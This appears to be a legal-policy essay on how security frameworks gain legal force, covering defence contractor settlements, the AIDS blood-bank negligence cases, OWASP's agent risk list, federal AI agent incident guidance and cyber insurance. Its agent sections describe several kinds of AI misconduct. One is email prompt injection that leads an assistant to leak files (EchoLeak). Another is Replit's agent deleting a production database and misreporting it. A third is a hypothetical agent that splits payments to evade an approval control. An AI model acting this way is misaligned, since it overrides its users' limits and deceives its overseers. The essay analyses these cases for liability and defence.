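| Raytheon and Nightwing, 2025 | $8.4 million | Raytheon used an internal system that did not meet SP 800-171, and had no security plan for it |
| Georgia Tech Research Corporation, 2025 | $875,000 | A laboratory lacked antivirus software, and the university reported a score of 98 for a campus-wide system that did not exist |

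The Justice Department's *Raytheon Companies and Nightwing Group to Pay $8.4M* dates the alleged conduct to between 2015 and 2021. Nightwing bought the business later, so a buyer can inherit the liability along with the contracts. According to Alston & Bird, the conduct involved 29 contracts and subcontracts, and the share for the whistleblower, a former director of engineering at Raytheon, was $1,512,000. When the government joined the case against Georgia Tech, the university said there had been no breach and no data leak, but even if true, that was not a defence to a claim about a false score.

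These settlements establish neither the facts nor the law, and a contractor may settle to avoid the risk of triple damages. The Aerojet case did produce a ruling on the hardest issue, whether a false statement about security is material. Aerojet argued that compliance could not have mattered, because the government knew that much of the defence industry did not fully comply and kept paying anyway. In 2019 a federal judge in California refused to dismiss the claim. The judge reasoned that even if the government did not expect full compliance, the extent of a company's failings might still have affected its decision, and the whistleblower alleged that Aerojet had not disclosed all of its failings. The case settled on the second day of trial in 2022.

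Aerojet's argument would be stronger if the government routinely paid contractors it knew were falling short of the requirements, because an unenforced requirement starts to look immaterial. A contractor might now cite the suspension of outside certification as evidence of indifference. That argument should be weak while the department insists on all 110 requirements. But according to Jenner & Block, the department has asked industry which requirements meaningfully reduce risk, and may be considering a shorter list. A contractor accused of ignoring a requirement that the department later dropped would have a better argument.

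### Duties to the government and duties to strangers

A contractor owes compliance with the 110 requirements to the government, not to everyone its poor security might harm. Suppose an attacker breaks into a contractor's network and steals military drawings and employees' bank details. The employees normally cannot sue under the defence contract because they are not parties to it. Any False Claims Act settlement goes to the government and the whistleblower. To recover their losses, the employees would probably need a negligence claim, which might succeed in Pennsylvania but fail in Georgia.

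The contract can also require more than the duty of care, or less. Under Hand's formula, a company may leave out a precaution that costs more than the harm it prevents. A defence contractor has promised to implement the listed measures and cannot omit one just because it would be poor value on its own network, though the programme allows some gaps at Level 2 for up to 180 days. The contract may require less because SP 800-171 is meant to keep government information confidential. If a contractor's AI agent deleted a supplier's files by mistake, the contractor might have met every requirement and still have been careless towards the supplier.

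The government can also release a contractor from a promise, as it did when it removed outside certification from existing contracts. Changing the contract does not waive a duty of care that the contractor owes to someone else.

The contract may still help a plaintiff who isn't a party to it. A contractor that had promised the military multi-factor authentication would struggle to persuade a jury that the measure was impracticable on the same network, much as the card networks' rules weakened Target's argument about a heavy burden. The promise would be evidence about breach, but the plaintiff would first have to establish a duty.

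NIST has begun to develop guidance on AI agents, and contracts could also make that guidance binding on suppliers well before any jury decides whether it amounts to reasonable care. A department could write the guidance into its contracts, requiring suppliers to follow it and to be truthful about whether they did.

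## Blood banks and AIDS: when an industry standard missed a new hazard

A company can follow a framework in full and still cause harm that the framework's drafters did not foresee or chose not to address. The closest legal precedent comes from medicine. In 1983 and 1984, US blood banks followed the standards of their trade association, the American Association of Blood Banks (AABB), while a new virus, HIV, spread through donated blood. Those standards did not call for laboratory tests that might have caught many infected donations. Patients sued the blood banks and later the AABB, and courts disagreed about whether either could be liable.

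### What blood banks knew, and when

Blood banks had no direct test for the AIDS virus until 1985. Before then, they could have used a surrogate test, which detects something else that infected people often have. The leading candidate was a test for antibodies to hepatitis B, a disease common among the groups most at risk of AIDS. In data from the federal Centers for Disease Control (CDC), about 88% of gay men with AIDS tested positive for these antibodies. The CDC expected about 5% of healthy people outside the high-risk groups to test positive.

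| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 1982 | The CDC reports AIDS in three men with haemophilia who had used a clotting product made from donated plasma |
| December 1982 | The CDC reports a possible case in an infant who had received blood from a donor who later developed AIDS |
| 4 January 1983 | A CDC task force urges blood banks to ask donors whether they belong to a high-risk group and to use surrogate tests; the AABB objects |
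| 13 January 1983 | The AABB and two other blood organisations recommend asking donors about symptoms, but oppose questions about sexual preference and advise against routine laboratory screening |
| Early 1983 | Commercial plasma centres, which pay their donors, begin direct questioning and surrogate testing |
| March 1983 | The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) issues recommendations close to the AABB's |
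| January 1984 | The *New England Journal of Medicine* publishes an article concluding that blood can transmit AIDS |
| April 1984 | The government announces that researchers have isolated the virus |
| March 1985 | The government approves a direct test |

The AABB had reasons for its position. The hepatitis test cost about $5, and blood banks using it would have had to turn away roughly one healthy donor in twenty. The CDC had tried it mainly on people already ill, whereas blood banks needed to find infected donors who felt well. Some experts also feared that people at risk would give blood to get tested.

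Patients had to prove that someone had been careless, because most states had ruled out strict liability, under which the seller of a defective product must pay for the injuries it causes, however careful the seller was. A Colorado statute of 1971 classified supplying blood as a medical service, not a sale, and limited liability to negligence and wilful misconduct. The legislature feared that liability without fault would restrict the supply. California had a similar law, and the California Court of Appeal applied it to a claim over blood infected with hepatitis in *Klaus v. Alameda-Contra Costa Medical Association Blood Bank, Inc*. Because of these laws, which predated AIDS, the AIDS lawsuits depended on what reasonable care required.

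### Colorado lets patients challenge a whole profession

Susie Quintana received infected plasma in May 1983, during surgery in Cortez, Colorado, for a gunshot wound. United Blood Services had collected it on 18 April, after revising its screening to follow the FDA's recommendations. The blood bank told donors about AIDS, asked about symptoms and invited people at risk to withdraw, but it did not ask donors directly whether they belonged to a high-risk group, and it ran no surrogate test. The donor later said under oath that the answer to at least one of six direct questions would have been "yes", so a stricter questionnaire might well have kept the blood out of the supply.

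The trial judge held the blood bank to a professional standard defined entirely by the blood banking industry's own practice. Quintana's lawyers wanted to call Marcus Conant, who had treated at least 3,000 patients with AIDS or related conditions, to testify that the entire industry had been careless. The judge refused because Conant did not work in blood banking. The judge also stopped Thomas Asher from criticising the industry's procedures, although Asher had thirty years' experience in the field. The jurors heard that they "cannot set up a standard of care on your own" and found for the blood bank.

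In *United Blood Services v. Quintana* (1992), the Supreme Court of Colorado ordered a new trial. It agreed that a professional standard applied, since screening blood takes medical expertise. But if following that standard were conclusive proof of care, the profession could fix the limit of its own liability, however low. The court quoted Hand's opinion about the tugs without radios and set out a procedure:

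1. Following the profession's standard creates a presumption of due care.
2. The patient may rebut it with expert evidence that the standard is "unreasonably deficient" because it omits readily available practices that offer substantially more protection. The expert may come from another field if sufficiently familiar with the standard.
3. If this persuades the jury, it decides the negligence claim on all the evidence. If not, it must accept the profession's standard and ask only whether the defendant met it.

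This gives defendants more protection than they have in an ordinary negligence case, where no such presumption limits the jury. Quintana had enough evidence to challenge the presumption because the CDC had published warnings and the plasma centres had already adopted stricter screening. The court expressed no opinion on whether the blood banks' standard was in fact deficient.

### California defers to the profession

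Sixteen days later, a California appeals court took the opposite view in *Osborn v. Irwin Memorial Blood Bank*, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Professional Negligence*. Michael Osborn caught the virus in February 1983, when he was three weeks old, from transfusions connected with heart surgery in San Francisco. A jury awarded him and his parents $750,000, but the trial judge threw out the negligence claim and the appeals court agreed.

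No blood bank in the country was using the hepatitis test to screen for AIDS that winter, so the family was in effect arguing that the entire profession was negligent. The court called this "untenable". It accepted Hand's rule for ordinary businesses, but not for professional decisions that a jury cannot assess without experts. It worried about lay jurors "aided by hindsight", and gave a 1974 case as an example of judges getting medicine wrong. Washington's highest court had held eye doctors negligent for not testing a patient under 40 for glaucoma, although experts on both sides said the profession did not require it. Later research found no convincing evidence that routine testing was worth the cost even for people over 40.

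The glaucoma example supports deferring to a profession that has had time to learn from experience. It is less persuasive for a new disease, when the common practice may be only a few weeks old. Irwin also had stronger facts than United Blood Services. It added questions about swollen lymph nodes and unexplained fevers three days after the CDC meeting, began asking about sexual contacts on 8 February, and ordered 10,000 hepatitis test kits two days later for a trial that began in March. So Irwin might have won in Colorado too. The choice between the two rules matters most for an organisation that ignores a warning because everyone else is ignoring it.

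American courts have mostly declined to treat computer programmers as professionals in this sense, so a company that builds AI agents would find it hard to invoke the California rule. A jury could then decide that the whole industry's practice was too lax.

### Liability of the body that wrote the standard

William Snyder contracted HIV from a transfusion during open-heart surgery in New Jersey on 23 August 1984. The hospital, the local blood bank and the other defendants settled or had the claims against them dismissed, leaving only the AABB, which had never handled the blood. After an eight-week trial, the jury found the AABB negligent for not recommending surrogate testing. It set damages at $1,350,000 and assigned 30% of the fault to the AABB, making it liable for $405,000. The Supreme Court of New Jersey upheld the verdict by six votes to one in *Snyder v. American Association of Blood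 Banks* (1996).

The duty rested on the AABB's control over blood banks and on the reliance it had encouraged. Its member centres collected about half the nation's blood. It inspected and accredited them every year, and New Jersey accepted those inspections in place of its own when renewing licences. The director of the blood bank that supplied Snyder's hospital called the AABB's standards "basically the Bible of the blood center", and testified that the centre would have adopted a laboratory test if the AABB had recommended one. That testimony also helped establish causation. The AABB knew that its voluntary standards had legal weight, because its lawyer had told members in December 1983 that courts "frequently cited" them as evidence of appropriate practice.

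The AABB argued that it owed no duty while the evidence was inconclusive. The court replied that harm has to be foreseeable, not certain. The AABB's own documents weakened this argument. At the CDC meeting in January 1983, the chairman of its committee on transfusion-transmitted disease, Joseph Bove, said he was unconvinced that blood could transmit AIDS. But a month earlier he had written that his "current best guess" was an infectious agent spread by blood, and a report that January advised that "the most we can do in this situation is buy time". By the time of Snyder's operation, researchers had isolated the virus and several blood banks in northern California were using the hepatitis test.

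Justice Garibaldi, dissenting, accepted that the AABB owed patients a duty but would have made it liable only for bad faith. No government health agency had recommended surrogate testing either, and immunity laws would have protected those agencies from a negligence claim. Garibaldi mainly worried that associations might stop writing standards or helping regulators if they had to pay for mistakes in work that mostly benefits the public. But she rejected complete immunity because the AABB also lobbied for the industry and gained from some of its own decisions.

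That worry persuaded the California Court of Appeal in *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999), which held that the AABB owed no duty to a baby infected during surgery in December 1984. The court reasoned that fear of liability could push an association into adopting a doubtful precaution too early. It could also discourage revision of an old standard, since a change might look like an admission that the old one was wrong. The court criticised its New Jersey counterpart for asking whether the AABB should have foreseen that blood could transmit AIDS, when the issue, in its view, was whether anyone could have foreseen that the omitted measures would reduce the risk. Studies in San Francisco and New York had suggested that the hepatitis test would not work well as a screen for AIDS.

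That is the right question about a missing precaution, but it mostly concerns breach. An association can owe patients a duty of care and still fulfil it by making a reasonable decision that turns out badly. According to the law firm Reed Smith (2000), the court also concluded that the AABB would not have breached a duty had it owed one. That finding would have been enough to protect the AABB without exempting all such associations from a duty of care.

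Courts elsewhere have also disagreed. In *Weigand v. University Hosp. of New York University Medical Center*, a New York court held that an association setting standards for blood collection owes a duty to the recipient of the blood, relying partly on the New Jersey decision. Bexis (2022), writing on a blog for defence lawyers, describes *DeLong*, in which a court rejected negligence claims against two non-profit bodies over voluntary safety standards for furniture.

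Some of this disagreement comes from how much control each body had. An earlier California decision had allowed claims against a plumbing association that kept pipes on its approved list after finding them defective. Building inspectors would not accept unlisted pipes. The judges in the AABB case distinguished that decision because it concerned inspecting and listing products, not recommending standards. On this reasoning, an organisation that certifies AI agents would run a greater risk of liability than OWASP, which cannot stop anyone from ignoring its lists. Federal immunity for policy decisions would probably protect NIST, as it protected the military when a former soldier claimed that it had adopted negligent screening standards for blood.

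### Judging an omission without hindsight

Jurors who know how the epidemic developed may find it hard to judge the risk as it looked at the time. Hand's formula helps because it requires an estimate of that earlier risk. Blood banks collected about 13 million units a year, so testing every unit at $5 would have cost $65 million. If each infection counts as a loss of $1.35 million, the figure in Snyder's case, the test had to prevent about 48 infections a year to be worth its cost. About three million people a year received transfusions, so a test that caught two thirds of infected donations would have been worth its cost if more than about one recipient in 40,000 was becoming infected. This estimate leaves out the cost of discarding healthy blood, which would raise the threshold.

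| Source of the estimate | Risk to each recipient | Worth testing? |
|---|---|---|
| The AABB and two other blood organisations, June 1983 | About 1 in 1,000,000 | No |
| A medical journal, February 1984 | About 1 in 100,000 | No |
| Plaintiffs' experts in the 1999 California case, looking back at 1984 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000 | Yes |

The first two estimates counted diagnosed cases, while the experts estimated the risk of infection. People could carry the virus for a long time before falling ill, so diagnoses lagged far behind infections. In December 1982, the CDC had warned of a long incubation period, and its task force feared that undiscovered cases greatly outnumbered reported ones. A careful blood bank therefore had reason at the time to distrust the low figures, although it could not have known the true rate.

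Under that much uncertainty, reasonable care may not require the expensive precaution, but it should at least require an organisation to investigate the warning and take cheap measures meanwhile. Asking donors direct questions costs very little, although the AABB considered such questions intrusive and doubted that donors would answer honestly. Irwin asked them and arranged to study the hepatitis test within weeks.

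The same approach would apply to a company whose AI agent causes a kind of harm that its framework does not mention. Following the framework would count in the company's favour. Published incident reports, stricter precautions at comparable firms, or messages from its own engineers describing the failure would count against it only if they predated the harm.

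## The first security frameworks for AI agents: OWASP's list and US federal guidance

The first frameworks written specifically for AI agents are all voluntary. OWASP published its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025. NIST began a programme to develop agent standards in February 2026, and three US agencies issued ten practices for handling incidents in October 2026.

Five features helped earlier security lists become binding: items that an assessor can check, stable wording, broad adoption, an official sponsor, and auditors. The payment card standard had nearly all of them, though its sponsors were the card brands rather than a government. The new frameworks for AI agents have fewer of these features.

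### OWASP's Top 10 for Agentic Applications

More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to the list, according to OWASP (2025). *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, led by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, lists reviewers from NIST, the Alan Turing Institute, Microsoft, Amazon, Cisco and Oracle. Some of the people involved work for security vendors, including Katz, who works for Tenable, and a reviewer who is chief technology officer of Zenity, which sells security for agents. A plaintiff could cite the range of expertise behind the list, while a defendant could reply that security vendors helped decide what counts as a risk.

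The short descriptions below follow a January 2026 presentation by Sotiropoulos (2026), in *Agentic Security*.

| Entry | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | An attacker plants instructions in text the agent reads and so changes what it is trying to do |
| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, for instance by deleting valid records as "old" |
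| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | The agent acts with credentials or permissions it should not have |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | A tool, model or other outside component the agent relies on is malicious or compromised |
| 5. Unexpected code execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False information in the agent's memory distorts its later decisions |
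| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, alters or replays messages between agents |
| 8. Cascading failures | One error spreads through a chain of connected agents |
| 9. Human-agent trust exploitation | People approve a harmful action because the agent's explanation sounds convincing |
| 10. Rogue agents | An agent departs from its intended purpose, sometimes while misreporting what it has done |

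The launch post gives a real incident or demonstration for six of the entries, but none for entries 3, 7, 8 and 9. Its example of a rogue agent is Replit's coding agent, which, in Sotiropoulos's account, invented a maintenance task, deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. A plaintiff could more easily prove that a harm was foreseeable if something similar had already happened in public, though an expert warning is also evidence.

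### How an email can redirect an office assistant

Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise a long email thread. In one of the messages, an outsider asks the assistant to send the whole thread and its attachments to an outside address. The assistant processes the employee's request and the emails together, so it may treat the outsider's request as part of its task and send out confidential files. Sotiropoulos takes the example from EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft's Copilot that attackers could exploit without the victim clicking on anything.

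Ordinary access controls may not stop this, because the assistant acts with the employee's own permissions. Sotiropoulos recommends giving agents narrower permissions, checking the content they read, monitoring their use and separating sensitive duties. None of these measures guarantees that the assistant will ignore the outsider, so a plaintiff in a negligence case might do better to focus on precautions that limit the damage. For example, an assistant that only summarises email does not need to send any, and removing that ability would cost very little.

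OWASP calls the general principle "least agency". TechRepublic's *OWASP Drops First AI Agent Risk List* explains it as granting an agent only the autonomy it needs for safe, bounded tasks. This is sensible advice but hard to audit, because two assessors could disagree about how much autonomy a task needs. They would be much less likely to disagree about whether a merchant had changed its default passwords, as the payment card standard requires.

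### Adoption and advertising

Some of the adoption that OWASP cites is of documents other than its new list. In the post launching the list, Sotiropoulos and colleagues report that Microsoft and NVIDIA had referred to OWASP's earlier guides on agents, and that GoDaddy had put one of OWASP's proposals into production. These companies had not adopted the list itself, which came out with the post.

There is some evidence that organizations have since used the list. LatticeFlow, a company that evaluates AI systems, has turned the ten risks into 41 controls with pass-or-fail tests. This makes it easier to check a system against the list, but LatticeFlow chose the tests, so a pass shows only that the system meets LatticeFlow's interpretation. FINOS's *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications* shows that the AI governance framework of FINOS, an open-source body for the financial industry, refers to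 at least six of the entries, so banks that use the framework will come across OWASP's list.

Neither example shows how many companies follow the list. OWASP's Adoption Challenge offers recognition and certification to organisations that put the list into practice, but the offer doesn't show how many have done so. No major audit firm or large buyer appears to have published a requirement to comply with the list. Sotiropoulos planned to map the list to AIUC-1, a certification standard for agents, which could eventually give auditors a reason to use the list.

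Marketing that uses the OWASP list is easier to find than evidence of custom. Palo Alto Networks' *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications 2026 Is Here* matches features of its Prisma AIRS product to individual OWASP risks. The company also worked with OWASP and praised the list in OWASP's announcement. In the same announcement, the security company HUMAN used its statement of support to recommend its own product for governing agents. SC Media's *OWASP guides defenders on the new risks posed by AI agents* is a favourable summary produced in partnership with the OWASP project. This suggests that sellers expect customers to recognise the list, but evidence of custom would have to show what those customers do.

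The wording has also varied. In the January presentation, the first entry appears as both "Agent Goal Hijack" and "Agent Behavior Hijack", and the sixth as both "poisoning" and "injection". These differences are minor, and some of the wording may come from a draft, since one slide is labelled "release candidate". The 2026 edition of OWASP's separate Top 10 for applications that use language models better shows how its lists change. OWASP (2026) compared the experts' ranking with data from thousands of real incidents. "Excessive agency", which means giving a system more power to act than it needs, rose from sixth place to third.

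Incident data should make the ranking more accurate, but a revision creates work for anyone whose contract cites the old edition. The contract would have to specify which edition applies, as the Defense Department did when it held its suppliers to Revision 2 of SP 800-171.

### NIST's AI Agent Standards Initiative

NIST launched its initiative on 17 February 2026, through its Center for AI Standards and Innovation. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* explains that companies may hold back from using agents if they doubt their reliability or cannot connect them to other systems. The initiative therefore aims to increase adoption as well as security. NIST's *AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) divides the work into three parts:

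- **Industry-led standards.** NIST holds technical meetings, looks for gaps, writes voluntary guidelines and works with international standards bodies.
- **Community-led protocols.** NIST tries to remove barriers that prevent agents from working together, while the National Science Foundation funds open-source projects.
- **Research.** NIST studies how to establish an agent's identity and develops security evaluations.

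NIST was still asking basic questions about how to secure agents. Its request for information closed on 9 March. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the request covered threats specific to agents, human oversight, secure development, and monitoring.

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026) proposed a project to show how companies could apply existing identity standards to agents. The project would link agents to the people they act for and record what the agents do. This matters in a lawsuit because the victim has to prove whose agent caused the harm. The records could also show who authorised the action. The first phase covers agents inside a company's own systems and leaves out agents from untrusted outside sources.

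Much of the paper consists of open questions, such as how to give an agent the least access it needs when nobody can fully predict what its task will require, and how to record an agent's actions so that nobody can tamper with the record. NIST planned to finish with a practice guide describing an example built from commercial products. Booth and colleagues state that each organisation must assess its own risks before it adopts such measures. A defendant could cite this to argue that NIST never meant one design to suit everyone, but that argument would not help a company that skipped the assessment.

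NIST has published several smaller documents since then. *Back to the Future*, a blog post from August, used public comments on the identity paper to warn against common mistakes. Booth and three colleagues continued the series in October with *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (2026). In November, NIST reported on a May workshop about AI incidents that had more than 400 participants. The report, *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), lists remaining work, including an update to NIST's main guide on incident response and a clearer division of responsibilities among those who develop, deploy and use AI models. That division would help a court decide which company should have taken a precaution.

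In May, CISA (2026), the US civilian cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on adopting AI agents, issued jointly with the National Security Agency (NSA) and agencies from Australia, Canada, New Zealand and Britain.

NIST's less prominent memorandum with the General Services Administration, which handles much of the federal government's purchasing, may matter more for turning voluntary guidance into binding duties. The memorandum is meant to support the evaluation of AI during procurement, and SP 800-171 became binding on military suppliers through purchasing contracts. However, the memorandum concerns evaluation for one government programme, USAi, and NIST does not describe it as requiring suppliers to follow any agent guidelines.

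### The ten practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026) is the closest thing to official US guidance on agents that take actions nobody requested. It follows from the federal AI Action Plan of 2025, which called for AI to become part of established incident response in government and business (Raunak and Cihon, *AI Incident Management*, 2026).

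The agencies write "super intelligence", or SI, where most people would write AI, and NIST has renamed its centre the *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* to match. The agencies define an SI agent as a system that receives information, interacts with an environment and acts autonomously towards a goal, so the practices are not limited to superhuman machines.

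| Stage | Practices |
|---|---|
| Prepare | 1. Put technical controls in place; 2. Get staff and the organisation ready to respond |
| Detect | 3. Watch for unexpected behaviour; 4. Check and protect the monitoring systems |
| Respond | 5. Gather, keep and study the evidence; 6. Limit and stop unwanted activity |
| Recover | 7. Confirm that containment works, and improve it, before agents restart |
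| Report | 8. Work with those affected; 9. Tell the government; 10. Inform the public |

The practices are mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with limited human supervision. *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents* (gHale, 2026) adds that the concern is especially with models before release and models with reduced safeguards. The agencies write that the practices "may also apply" to deployers, those who put agents to use. Four days after publication, the NSA (2026) strongly encouraged all organisations using the technology to adopt them.

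The difference could decide how much weight the practices carry in a particular lawsuit. They are directly relevant to a laboratory that lost control of an agent during testing. A shop that bought a finished agent to answer customers could fairly object that the agencies wrote the practices for someone else. The shop's opponent would cite the NSA's broader appeal, but that appeal comes from a press release and does not adapt the practices to a small business.

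The agencies print the codes of corresponding Cybersecurity Framework outcomes next to many of their recommendations. The recommendation to limit an agent's access to what its task needs, for example, carries the code for the outcome on access permissions. A company that claims to follow the framework would therefore struggle to dismiss that recommendation as novel. But following the framework does not by itself satisfy the recommendations that have no code, such as the one to give agents clear instructions about the scope of a task.

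Some items are easier to assess than others. An assessor could check whether an organisation has run a drill or opened a channel for outsiders to report incidents, but the advice to "abide by good engineering practices" is almost as open-ended as the legal standard of reasonable care.

### What counts as an uninstructed action

The practices address what the agencies call control incidents, in which an agent takes "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise the policies, controls or security measures its operator uses to define the task or keep it under human oversight. An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an attacker directed the agent to take it. The incident need not affect anyone outside the company.

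A footnote applies this to prompt injection. If an agent obeys an attacker's hidden instructions, the agencies regard the resulting action as instructed, so they do not treat it as the primary cause of a control incident.

Take an agent that pays a company's bills and must get approval for any payment above $10,000. Three mishaps would fall into different categories:

- An invoice contains hidden instructions, and the agent pays a criminal. An attacker instructed this action, so it is not a control incident in itself.
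- The agent splits a $30,000 bill into smaller payments to avoid asking for approval, although nobody told it to. This is an uninstructed action that defeats a control, and it would be a control incident if it is significant.
- The agent misreads a bill for $1,000 and pays $1,100. Nobody instructed the error, but it is probably too small to count and defeats no control.

If someone noticed the split payments just before they went out, the agencies would probably call it a near-miss, meaning an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of a control incident.

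The federal definition of a control incident covers problems caused by an AI system, whereas a cybersecurity incident is usually understood as one in which a computer system is the target. An agent might break into another company's network, which would be both kinds of incident, or it might make an unauthorised payment without any security breach. The difference matters because most data security laws and cases concern stolen data. OWASP's list also deals mostly with attackers, although its entry on rogue agents overlaps with the federal definition.

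The government does not yet define control incidents consistently. The NSA's press release describes them as significant actions with real-world effects "outside of the user's intent". The payment to the criminal fits that description because the user never wanted it, but the footnote excludes it. Anyone who uses the term in a contract, insurance policy or statute will have to specify which definition applies.

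Neither version determines who pays for the harm. Under negligence law, a developer can be liable for something nobody told its agent to do if it failed to take reasonable care against foreseeable harm. The practices help plaintiffs show that the harm was foreseeable, because the agencies advise developers to expect agents to find and exploit security weaknesses frequently. The hidden instructions in the invoice would not excuse the company either, if its own carelessness had made the criminal's task easier. The courts in the Wyndham and UPMC cases rejected a similar excuse about hackers.

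### How ready the texts are to harden

| Feature | OWASP's agent list | NIST's identity project | October 2026 practices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Items that can be checked | Few in the list itself; LatticeFlow has added tests | Mostly questions and principles so far | Some |
| Stable wording | First edition, with varying names | Still in development | First version; the agencies expect details to change |
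| Broad adoption | References and product claims, but little documented use by buyers | No finished guide to adopt | Too recent to tell |
| Official sponsor | None, though a NIST employee reviewed it | NIST | NIST, the NSA and CISA |
| Auditors | No established scheme | None | Recommended, but no official scheme |

Apostol Vassilev, a NIST employee, sat on the review board for OWASP's list and wrote that the guidance "sets a new standard" for agent security, but his praise does not make the list NIST policy. On its own page, OWASP (2025) more modestly calls the list "a clear starting point".

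The October practices have the strongest sponsorship, and they are beginning to attract vendors. Nozomi Networks' *Applying CAISSI Super Intelligence Incident Readiness Guidance to OT* already maps the company's monitoring products to them. As with OWASP's list, this is evidence of marketing but provides little evidence of what AI developers do.

A framework does not need all five features to gain legal force. The card industry wrote OWASP's web list into PCI DSS even though the list had no official sponsor. The Cybersecurity Framework has a sponsor and is widely adopted, but it has gained little force in the courts. This suggests that legal force depends heavily on whether somebody with power over a company demands compliance. A customer or insurer could already write the more specific October practices into a contract. Someone would first have to turn the vague items into tests, as LatticeFlow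 has tried to do with OWASP's list.

### What "voluntary" means in court

The agencies call the practices voluntary, so the practices are not a legal requirement. A company that ignores them has broken no statute, so a plaintiff cannot use them to establish negligence per se. The practices also cannot create a duty of care where a state's courts have refused to recognise one.

The label does not prevent a court from admitting the practices as evidence of what reasonable care required. Official advice can count against a company without being binding, as with the FTC guidebook in *Wyndham*. A judge could let a jury hear that three federal agencies had recommended a precaution that a developer omitted. The developer could answer that the advice was too new, was meant for other companies or would have cost too much to follow, and the jury would weigh those answers along with the recommendation.

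A developer can also bind itself to the practices by promising a customer or the public that it will follow them.

The practices can show what developers should have known after October 2026, but they are much weaker evidence about earlier events, such as the July 2026 incident involving OpenAI's agents and the AI company Hugging Face. A plaintiff in such a case would need to cite warnings from before the incident, and OWASP's list might qualify.

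Following the practices may also create evidence against a company. Developers that record incidents and near-misses will have written proof of what they knew, and plaintiffs may be able to obtain it. Internal documents helped defeat the AABB in New Jersey. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise a developer to write less down. Utah dealt with a similar problem by providing that a risk assessment does not count as notice of a threat, and a legislature could do the same for near-miss reports. Even without such protection, keeping no records would still be risky, since a jury could treat the absence of monitoring as careless.

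### Whether there is a custom yet

One objection is that practice is too unsettled for any of these texts to count as custom. Much of the evidence for this comes from the people who write the guidance. In its August post, NIST acknowledged that identity specialists were "still coalescing" around preferred ways to deploy agents, and that standards may not exist for deciding when an agent should ask a person for approval. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops identity standards, told NIST that the infrastructure agents rely on "is still maturing". Sotiropoulos described the models for agent identity and trust as "emerging but immature".

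There are also several competing texts. CoSAI, an industry coalition, published *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) in March, after OWASP's list and before the joint guidance that CISA announced. A company accused of ignoring one text may be able to show that it followed another.

The sceptic is probably right about custom, since these documents mostly describe what experts think companies should do. NIST reports that, in practice, people commonly share their own passwords with agents, and companies give agents long-lived access keys that open far more than the task requires. If common practice set the standard of care, these habits would be acceptable.

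But under Hand's rule in the tug case, a plaintiff can win without showing that a precaution was customary if it was available, effective and worth its cost, so the lack of a custom protects companies more on some issues than on others. NIST notes that tools for issuing short-lived, narrowly limited credentials already exist, and that security specialists have warned against sharing passwords for decades. A company whose agent caused a loss using a permanent credential with unrestricted access would have a weak excuse, even though agents are new.

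Human approval is harder to judge. NIST warns that people who receive too many requests start to click "allow" without thinking. In the earlier example of the company whose agent pays clients' bills, the approval step cost $200,000 a year and was meant to cut a 5% chance of a $10 million loss to 1%. If tired employees caught only a quarter of the bad payments, the chance would fall to 3.75%, and the step would reduce expected losses by $125,000 a year, less than it cost. A plaintiff who relied on a framework's general advice to keep a human involved would still need evidence that people using this system would have stopped the payment.

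## Insurance and certification for AI agents

An insurer can make a checklist binding without any statute or court ruling, because companies want insurance and the insurer sets the terms. Cyber insurers have already done this with ordinary security measures. For AI agents, one company now sells a certificate and insurance linked to it, while many general insurers have begun to exclude AI losses altogether.

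### How an insurer can require security measures

An insurer can ask about a security measure on the application form and refuse cover to companies that lack it, or offer a discount to those that have it. It can also make the measure a condition of the policy, so that a company that drops the measure may lose its right to claim. Finally, it can exclude a type of loss, leaving the company to bear that loss or buy separate cover.

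*Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a July study of how to insure agents, reports that cyber insurers take up to 25% off for excellent security, such as multi-factor authentication and reliable backups. A company with a $200,000 premium could save $50,000 a year, and it knows in advance how much it can save by taking precautions. Negligence law also gives it a reason to take them, but the company learns what its carelessness costs only after an accident and a lawsuit.

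The study's lead author, Cristian Trout, works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), which sells certification and insurance for agents. The study discloses that three of its authors are AIUC employees, though its title page lists four people from the company. Other contributors, from insurers, universities and AI developers, do not necessarily endorse all its claims.

### A wrong answer on an application form

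In July 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel a $1 million cyber policy held by International Control Services (ICS), an electronics manufacturer. According to Reed Smith (2022), Travelers alleged that ICS had said it required multi-factor authentication for email, remote access and internal systems such as servers, but had used it only on its firewall. Insurance Journal's *Travelers Wants Out of Contract With Insured That Allegedly Misrepresented MFA Use* (2022) called the suit possibly one of the first of its kind.

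ICS's president signed the application in March, the policy began on 4 April, and ransomware hit the company in May. By late August the two sides had settled. Insurance Journal (2022) reported that they agreed the policy was void "from its inception" and that nobody could claim under it for any past, present or future loss. ICS therefore lost cover even for losses that had nothing to do with authentication. Because the parties settled, no court decided whether the answer was false or how serious a wrong answer has to be to void a policy.

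A customer suing ICS for negligence would have had to show that wider authentication was worth its cost and would have prevented the loss. Travelers made the simpler argument that ICS's answer about authentication had affected the insurer's decision to accept the risk. A defence contractor that reports a false security score becomes liable in much the same way. Cancelling a policy can also hurt outsiders, because a company without insurance may be unable to pay the people it has harmed.

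### Underwriters Laboratories

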